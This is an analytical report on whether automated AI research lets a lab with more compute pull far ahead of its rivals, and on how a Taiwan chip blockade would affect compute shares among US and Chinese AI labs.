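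The table assumes that neither lab gets new chips. If both labs quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, the leader achieves in 10.4 months what the rival achieves in 12. Its head start never exceeds 3.3 months, the time the rival needs to match the leader's present compute. With constant compute, the head start keeps growing and passes ten months by the end of the rival's fifth year. So rapid growth in the shared supply of chips helps the rival, and a shortage that slowed both labs equally would lengthen the leader's head start.

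The relevant ratio is also that of the labs' research compute. If OpenAI had only 1.1 to 1.4 times as much research compute as Anthropic, it would reach the 12-month point in 10.1 to 11.4 months.

### How close research is to the threshold

Whether progress crosses the threshold depends on λ divided by β, which economists call the returns to research. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If it is above 1, each round of progress adds more research effort than the next round requires.

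In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates these returns by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of staff at leading labs. His central estimate is 1.07, just above the threshold, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. He also collects earlier estimates, mostly based on training efficiency, with central values that include 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought give a range of 1 to 4.

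If the returns are *r* and *r* is below 1, the leader's software advantage eventually levels off at the compute ratio raised to the power *r*/(1 − *r*). With a compute ratio of 1.46, returns of 0.45 would eventually give the leader software 1.4 times as good as its rival's, and returns of 0.83 would make it 6.3 times as good. With returns of 1 or more, the lead would have no limit. The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from a software lead slightly smaller than the compute lead to one that grows without limit.

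These estimates also come from years when people did the research. Tadepalli's own model doesn't assume that AI will ever do all of it. In the model, AI can do a growing share of the tasks and people do the rest. Because the tasks depend on one another, the human ones limit total output. With his central assumptions, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise research output only about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%.

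Progress keeps accelerating in this model only if AI both becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do and learns new ones fast enough. When Tadepalli drew his inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws. He warns against treating the 49% as a probability, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and the data are noisy. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing only the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

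He also deliberately leaves out the chips that labs need for experiments and training. His model counts only the chips that run the AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of the other chips would stop the acceleration.

### Can more AI researchers replace experiments?

An AI researcher who thinks of a better training method usually has to test it by training models. If automation gives a lab a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips for tests, most of them may have to wait for chips. But they could use that time to choose better experiments, run smaller ones, and get more information out of each.

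Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. If labs respond by using about 20% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2 and the two are good substitutes. If labs barely change the mix, the elasticity is near zero, as it is for buses and drivers. A company with 50 buses gains little from a 51st driver on the same shift. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output, however much of the other there is.

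Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of around 30 at most. A lab that got near this very high ceiling a few months before its rivals could gain a great deal. The ceiling falls quickly as the elasticity does. If labour and compute have equal weight in the formula, an elasticity of 0.5 allows no more than a doubling.

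Because the formula treats both inputs alike, the same elasticity also implies that unlimited compute would speed up a fixed group of human researchers by no more than about 30 times. AI developers have multiplied their compute by far more than that over the years, so it seems doubtful that one elasticity can describe so wide a range. Davidson also quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other.

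Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. They used two methods to measure how much the labs increased compute per employee in response, and got opposite answers.

| What researchers combine with | Estimated elasticity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | More AI researchers can largely make up for scarce compute |
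| Experiments near the size of the lab's largest models | −0.10 | More AI researchers are almost useless without more experiments |

The estimated elasticity is negative, which the economic model doesn't allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results differ because the largest models kept growing. A unit of compute became cheaper, but the price of an experiment at nearly full size rose faster than wages. More efficient software doesn't let a lab run more of these large experiments, because it also lets the lab train a better full-size model with the same chips, and the experiments have to keep pace with that model.

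Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every lab. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's 2024 compute use, since final training runs used less compute than experiments and other research did. The first estimate depends less on this assumption, but it ignores that useful experiments get larger as models do.

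Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill take a middle position in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They use an elasticity of 1 and give compute about two-thirds of the weight in research. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding compute for experiments then raises research output by only 26%. This cuts the returns to research about threefold, to below the threshold. They would prefer to settle the question by experiment, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

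This choice affects the leader's advantage more than fairly large changes in β do. The next table again uses a compute ratio of 1.46, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the values that produced a runaway lead above.

| Role of experimental compute | Leader's eventual software ÷ rival's |
|---|---|
| AI researchers can fully replace it | No limit |
| It has two-thirds of the weight, with an elasticity of 1 | 2.3 |
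| It sets the pace, with an elasticity below 1 | 1.6 |

In the last row, chip supply still limits software progress, so any shortage that keeps the compute ratio modest also keeps the software ratio fairly modest, and the fifth premise holds. In the first row, supply from TSMC and the memory makers no longer limits how large the gap between labs can become.

### Improvements that need large training runs

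Some improvements are worth more to a lab with more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions they tested saved less than half the compute, whatever the size of the model. The big exception was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which all leading language models now use. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The saving was about 350-fold when extrapolated to the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, which was well below that of the largest models.

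This switch and a better rule for balancing model size against training data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. If future gains are similar, a lab with constant compute would soon get little benefit from its AI researchers' best ideas. It might not even discover those ideas, because they can look unimpressive in small tests.

Cunningham and colleagues work out an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only until there is too little training compute to use further improvements. Capability then stops at a level proportional to the square of training compute. A lab with 1.46 times its rival's training compute would end up 2.1 times as capable, however many AI researchers either lab had.

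The historical figures suggest a milder effect. The efficiency of Transformers relative to the LSTM rose by about 63% a year while training compute grew about fourfold a year. If that relationship holds, a lab with 1.46 times as much training compute gets roughly 14% more efficiency from the same invention. Gundlach and colleagues are right that larger developers gain more, but the difference is quite small between two leading labs and greatest between a leading lab and a university.

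The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the 350-fold figure depends on extending a trend far beyond that scale. The analysis also stops at 2023. Since then, labs have gained a lot from reinforcement learning, in which models improve by attempting tasks and receiving a score, and these gains may depend on scale differently.

### What the labs measured in 2026

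AI already does a good deal of the work at the leading labs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code from chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with its researchers' decisions. The 2025 models made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

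OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher used close to $0 of AI a day in February and about $600 a day by late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day would total $150,000 per researcher. Willison guesses that a steep rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

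These figures measure how much AI the labs use, and more use doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Lines of code are an especially poor guide, since an agent can easily write more than a task needs. Anthropic tried to measure automation more directly, as Tadepalli describes, by dividing its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighting them by staff time and rating how far AI had automated each. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Despite this increase, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

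This is not very surprising, because a large gain in researchers' productivity may speed up software progress only modestly. In a survey published with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's technical staff put their own productivity gain at about fourfold. If labour has a third of the weight in research and compute the rest, a fourfold gain multiplies research output by 1.6. With λ = 0.5, software then improves only about 26% faster. The fourfold figure is probably also too high. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers in 2026, and they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

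Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to check whether AI progress was already self-reinforcing. They calculate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. This assumes that doubling research effort doubles software efficiency, and that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025, when it launched its coding agent, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

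An average over more than a year can hide a recent rise, though, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been getting stronger. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says that the two coauthors who work at METR cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. So the lab data are evidence against a runaway lead in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028.

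In a more controlled test with a similar result, METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each 1% improvement taking roughly 16 hours of work. Each AI model started from one of the later records and could spend up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that they made only small further improvements.

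*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave the rest to people. If this is right, automation may speed up progress only briefly. Suppose a lab's training costs come equally from two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the lab's costs fall only by half. A leading lab would get this gain first, but its rivals could catch up while it waited for progress on the other process.

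### From a better model to more chips

A software lead can also grow through sales. A better model earns more revenue, which pays for more compute, which helps produce the next model. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model and note that it can work for a single firm as well as for the whole economy, as long as the firm can buy more chips without substantially changing their price. That condition doesn't hold when suppliers have sold out.

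Suppose the leader has 1.46 times its rival's compute and, after a year, software 1.23 times as good, so it earns 1.8 times as much revenue. Over the next year, the two labs' combined compute quadruples. If they divide all the new chips in proportion to revenue, the compute ratio rises from 1.46 to 1.70. If earlier contracts commit three-quarters of the new chips in proportion to current compute, and the labs divide only the rest by revenue, the ratio rises to just 1.52. The multi-year memory agreements slow the loop in this way.

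The loop is also slow compared with the research lead. After a year, the leader in the main example is about two months ahead. If its extra revenue buys compute that arrives 12 to 18 months later, as with the capacity behind Anthropic's recent growth, its rival will have matched the model that earned the revenue long before the compute arrives. The leader may have a newer model by then, so the loop doesn't stop, but each cycle takes more than a year.

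The loop can speed up because investors finance much of the labs' spending based on expected revenue, so a lab that looks likely to win can order chips before it has earned anything from its lead. A lab can also speed it up by renting chips that are already running, as Anthropic did from SpaceX. The loop doesn't always favour the lab with the most compute, since Anthropic started the year with less than OpenAI.

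Whether a small compute lead compounds depends largely on whether AI speeds up only software or also chip design and manufacturing. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that an explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while a "full-stack" explosion, which also includes chip production, would spread it across many countries and industries. One lab can run the software feedback loop in its own data centers. The full-stack loop also needs TSMC, the memory makers and their equipment suppliers, which would still supply several labs.

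### Copying the leader

The equation assumes that neither lab learns from the other. Suppose instead that the rival can reproduce every improvement six months after the leader makes it. With a compute ratio of 1.46 and constant compute, the leader takes nearly two and a half years to get six months ahead, so copying makes no difference until then. After that, copying stops the gap from growing beyond six months.

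The NanoGPT contributors whom METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and a rival that copies only the successes can skip that work. It could also have its own AI researchers figure out how a newly released model works. But automation may cut off some of the usual ways ideas spread between labs. A lab that relies on AI researchers has fewer people who might leave for a competitor, and if its lead is worth more, it has less reason to publish its methods or release its best model early.

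A fixed delay also leaves a lab further behind when progress is faster. If software efficiency triples every year, a lab six months behind has software about 58% as efficient as the leader's. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the figure falls to 32%, and if it rises tenfold a month, to a millionth. Copying at the present speed would therefore keep the labs close only while progress stayed near its present pace.

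## A Taiwan supply disruption

Nearly every accelerator the leading labs use passes through Taiwan, which lies in an earthquake zone and which China claims as its own. If Taiwanese production stopped, almost no new chips would reach the labs, and each would have to rely on its existing compute. The compute ratios between them would probably stay fixed for a few months, but could still change a lot over several years.

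### How much of the supply is in Taiwan

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chip production depend on what is counted. Bloomberg Economics, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), estimates that Taiwan has 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips, based on 2024 data. That world total presumably includes factories where Intel and Samsung make their own processors. The Global Taiwan Institute (2026) says TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for the wafers that accelerators use.

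Taiwan's share is slightly lower than TSMC's because TSMC also makes 4-nanometre chips, part of the N5 family, at a fab in Arizona. TSMC originally planned for the fab to produce 20,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI estimates that the world supplied 3.2 to 3.5 million N3 and N5-class wafers for 2025's chips, so at the planned output Arizona would provide about 7% of that and leave Taiwan with a little over 80%. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab was still increasing production in July 2026, so Taiwan's share was probably somewhat higher. The newest accelerators need N3 wafers, and all of TSMC's come from Taiwan until its overseas N3 fabs open.

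Packaging is even more concentrated. The Blackwell dies that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging (The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*). Amkor signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC in June (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026)). It should be able to do the work in Arizona from 2028, and TSMC's own American plant should follow in 2029. Domino Theory reports that new packaging plants will need at least another year to reach good yields. GlobalFoundries will make interposers in New York from 2028, but its contract doesn't cover attaching the chips to them (Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*).

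The lack of packaging matters because Arizona could otherwise supply a lot of compute. At up to 25 B200s per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would provide dies for 6 million B200s a year, or 15 million H100e, which is three-quarters of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. The real number would be lower because the fab has other customers. Even so, after a cutoff the United States would probably run short of packaging long before wafers.

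TSMC plans to expand mainly in Taiwan. On its October earnings call, it said it would build 13 new fabs and advanced packaging plants there over the next few years, compared with five or six overseas.

### What would stop and what would continue

The table assumes that a blockade cuts Taiwan off in late 2026 without fighting elsewhere.

| Source of compute | Effect of the cutoff |
|---|---|
| Chips already installed | They keep running |
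| Finished chips outside Taiwan | Owners can still install them, if they have the other server parts |
| TSMC's Arizona fab | It can make wafers while its supplies last, but has nowhere to send the dies for CoWoS |
| Samsung and SK hynix memory | Korean factories keep running, though SK hynix gets the base dies for its HBM4 from TSMC |
| Micron memory | Plants in the United States and Japan keep running, but Micron loses its large DRAM plants in Taiwan |
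| Samsung's and Intel's foundries | They keep running, but have little spare capacity and can't make a chip designed for TSMC without a redesign |

The labs would feel the full effect only after a delay. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a chip's processor dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships. Roughly four months' worth of processors would be stuck in Taiwan, but chips that had already left would keep reaching data centers. If a cutoff had come at the end of 2025, installing the chips already sold but not yet running would have raised the world's running compute by 25% to 67%. Nvidia's unsold stock outside Taiwan would have added a little more.

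Some of these chips might go unused until other parts arrive. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems depend on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip would not help, because TSMC makes it too.

A war would also threaten the memory supply. According to an earlier Bloomberg estimate carried by The Columbian, a blockade would cut output of phones and other advanced electronics by 60%, and a war would cut it by 85% because the world would also lose most of its access to South Korean chips.

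### Likelihood, length and cost

In March 2026, US intelligence agencies said that China did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification (The Straits Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*). In October, The Straits Times reported that US officials thought an invasion before 2028 was unlikely, but that the risk could rise if the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, won Taiwan's 2028 election (*US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline*, 2026).

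Public forecasts are consistent with this, though they are older. In autumn 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 15% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2028, answering a question casens posed in 2022, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* Bettors on Manifold, another forecasting site, put the chance at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, according to the forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. The post's author thought 22% was a bit high and had bet accordingly.

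Estimates for a blockade vary much more. On Metaculus, 86 forecasters gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030. Bloomberg Economics considers a total blockade improbable because it could start a war without giving China control of the island. The Metaculus figure comes from a small group and seems high, but a blockade is probably more likely than an invasion.

China could also disrupt trade without declaring a blockade. Hanacek and Richards point out in *Asymmetric Spending* that a few attacks, harassment and the cost of insurance were enough to keep many ships away from the Strait of Hormuz. Finished processors can leave Taiwan by air, but most of the fuel for its power stations arrives by sea, so pressure on shipping could shut down the fabs while flights were still running. A milder energy shock would not necessarily stop production. The closure of Hormuz disrupted 20% of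 the world's supply of liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%, yet Epoch AI expected little effect on the growth of AI compute unless the war escalated dramatically.

Earthquakes have caused much shorter interruptions. After a magnitude-7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC said it had more than 70% of its fab equipment working again within ten hours. A stronger earthquake closer to the main fabs could do more damage, but one earthquake is unlikely to stop all of TSMC's sites for long because they are spread along the west of the island.

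Bloomberg Economics estimates that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world GDP, and that a year-long blockade would cost 5.3%. Bloomberg assumes that industries that use chips would cut production in line with the fall in chip supply, then adds the effects of lost trade and financial panic. Stockpiles would reduce the damage, but losing chips that no other factory could make would increase it. If every industry that needs chips shut down completely, a war would cost more than 15% of world GDP.

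The one-year length is a simplification to make the scenarios comparable. Bloomberg Economics thinks a war might last a few months and a blockade would end much sooner than a year. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity directly at risk (The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*). That is well below Bloomberg's figure, partly because it excludes sanctions, escalation and other indirect effects.

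### The freezing argument

If no new chips arrive, the richer of two labs can't outbid the other for them, so the ratio of their compute stays the same, as in the earlier two-lab example.

The frozen ratio could depend partly on when deliveries happen to arrive. A lab whose compute grows fourfold a year gains about 41% in three months, since 4^(1/4) is 1.41. Suppose labs A and B each have 2 million H100e and each expects a single delivery of 0.83 million that quarter. A's arrives a week before a blockade begins, and B's is due a week after it begins. A then has 2.83 million and B still has 2 million. Normally B would catch up within two weeks, but A keeps about 1.4 times B's compute for as long as the blockade lasts.

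Most labs receive chips at several sites throughout the quarter, so an accidental lead would usually be smaller. If one lab's deliveries all ran a month ahead of the other's, the ratio of their compute would be frozen at 1.12. But a single site can now be large enough to cause a much bigger gap. Adding 0.72 million H100e would have increased OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 by 41%, and its Abilene campus is planned to hold more than that.

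A delay to B's data center would do less harm than a delay to its chip shipment. If the chips were already in an American warehouse when the blockade began, B could install them once the building was ready, unless someone else had a better claim to them.

### Why the ratios would still move

Cloud owners could take capacity back from the labs that rent it. If Google had moved 0.3 million H100e from Anthropic to Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, the ratio of DeepMind's compute to Anthropic's would have risen from 1.3 to 2.1. Contracts would slow this down. A blockade of Taiwan would not damage data centers elsewhere, so Google would struggle to use it to justify cutting off an existing tenant. It could more easily justify failing to deliver capacity it had promised but not yet built.

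SpaceX could act faster, because from early 2027 it can end its agreements with Anthropic at short notice. That would undo the large shift in compute from xAI to Anthropic without any new chips. SpaceX would lose the rent, but a blockade would make the chips more valuable for its own research.

Governments might requisition compute too. A war over Taiwan would be an obvious reason to issue priority orders, and the military might want existing data centers as well as new chips. If two labs had 2 million H100e each and the government took half a million from the cloud company serving one of them, the other lab would have 1.33 times as much compute.

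A lab could also move compute from serving users to research. Suppose that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used half of its 1.74 million H100e for research and Anthropic used 60% of its 1.19 million. OpenAI would then have 1.2 times as much research compute as Anthropic. If each moved half of its remaining compute to research, the ratio would rise to 1.4. The lab that serves more users can move more compute, but it gives up more revenue. DeepMind and Meta's lab could probably bear that loss more easily, since their parent companies have other income.

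Chips also fail. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 148 unexpected interruptions from faulty GPUs and another 72 from faulty HBM (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). If each had destroyed a GPU, the cluster would have lost chips at a rate of about 9% a year. The true rate of permanent loss is surely lower, because a restart or repair fixes many faults, but repairs would become harder as spare parts ran out.

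Even if 9% of chips failed each year, the stock would shrink by only about 2% in three months, compared with 25% in three years. Failures change the compute ratio only if one lab loses chips at a faster rate than another. If A and B started with equal stocks and lost 5% and 9% a year respectively, A would have 1.14 times as much compute as B after three years. Obsolescence would matter less than usual, because rivals wouldn't be installing much better chips.

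Finally, some chips would still be for sale, and a small number would matter more when nobody else was growing. If one lab with 2 million H100e got 160,000 B200s (0.4 million H100e), it would gain a 20% lead over an equal rival. At 14 packages per wafer, packaging that many chips in a year would take fewer than 1,000 interposer wafers a month, or about 1.4% of TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2025. An outside packager might be able to do this, though it would need time to qualify the process.

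### Owning and renting

A lab that owns its chips doesn't have to worry about a landlord, but it has other risks.

| Problem during a cutoff | Lab that owns its chips | Lab that rents |
|---|---|---|
| Rents rise | It can use the chips or rent them out at the higher price | It pays more once any fixed-price contract ends |
| Another lab wants the chips | It can refuse | The cloud owner may let them go elsewhere when the contract ends |
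| Chips fail | It has to find replacements | The cloud owner may have to replace them, if it has spares |
| Revenue or funding falls | It still owes any debt on the chips | It still owes rent if it can't cancel |

Owning chips protects a lab less if it has borrowed heavily. Epoch AI notes that a company may use a cluster as collateral for its debts. Bloomberg Economics warns that a Taiwan crisis could cause a crash in AI shares and investment. A lab that defaulted in such a crash could lose its chips, while a renter with plenty of cash and a ten-year contract could keep its compute.

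DeepMind is in the strongest position of the five, because Google owns the chips, has large profits and can reclaim capacity from tenants as contracts expire. OpenAI is more exposed, since it might have trouble paying its indebted cloud suppliers if investors stopped funding AI.

### Slower progress, and Chinese labs

A cutoff would slow the American labs together, but it wouldn't stop progress. If a lab's compute quadruples and its software efficiency triples each year, its effective compute grows twelvefold. Without new chips, only the threefold software gain would remain, which is about 44% of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. Progress could be slower still if improving software requires ever larger experiments.

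Differences in research would then explain more of the gap between labs. If AI had automated most research by that point, a lab that had more compute when the chip supply was cut off could also get steadily further ahead in software, because its rival would no longer receive new chips to help it keep up.

Chinese labs would lose a smaller share of their new supply. Huawei's current accelerators come mainly from factories in mainland China, and Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In Bloomberg's war scenario, production of advanced electronics falls by 75% outside China, while Chinese manufacturers face a 30% shortage of chips.

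Chinese companies would still lose some important sources of compute. TSMC makes many of their Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI notes that they can also rent compute abroad. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that in a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. It leaves open which country would gain relative to the other, but says the United States might keep much of its lead.

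Chinese labs would probably catch up only slowly. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies that China could make roughly 0.25 million H100e itself in 2026. If that output doubled every year, China would need three years to make as much compute as OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, and several Chinese labs and many other companies would have to share it. A cutoff would therefore narrow the gap, but only if it lasted a long time.

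### Three months or several years

The effect of a three-month blockade depends on whether the fabs keep running. If they do, finished chips pile up in Taiwan and ship when the blockade ends. In the earlier example, B would then receive its delayed 0.83 million H100e and catch up with A, if the seller honoured the order.

If the fabs stop and lose the wafers in production, TSMC has to start again. Wafers take 16 weeks to become shipped chips, so a three-month stoppage would mean nearly seven months without new chips, plus the time needed to restart the equipment. Bloomberg Economics thinks restarting exports could take months if the fabs have been idle. B might never receive its delivery, but its disadvantage would still shrink once supply recovered. If A and B each received 4 million H100e over the following year, A's lead would fall from 1.4 times B's compute to 1.14 times.

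During a cutoff of several years, owners could let contracts expire, lenders could seize chips, and governments could decide who should have them. Published estimates of how long such a shortage could last vary widely. The forum post on Taiwan and AI timelines cites one prediction that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that the world's processor output would stay at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. In the second case, most of the world's AI compute would come from chips installed before the war, and at a failure rate of 9% a year, half of them would have failed after a little over seven years.

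Fifteen years seems too pessimistic if the factories outside Taiwan survive. Amkor plans to finish a second, larger part of its Arizona packaging campus by the end of 2029, and governments would presumably pay a great deal to speed up such projects. Arizona's fabs could then supply large numbers of accelerators again, although they would still need equipment, materials and engineers that now come partly from Taiwan. A lab that got most of Arizona's output could overtake one that had far more compute when the crisis began.
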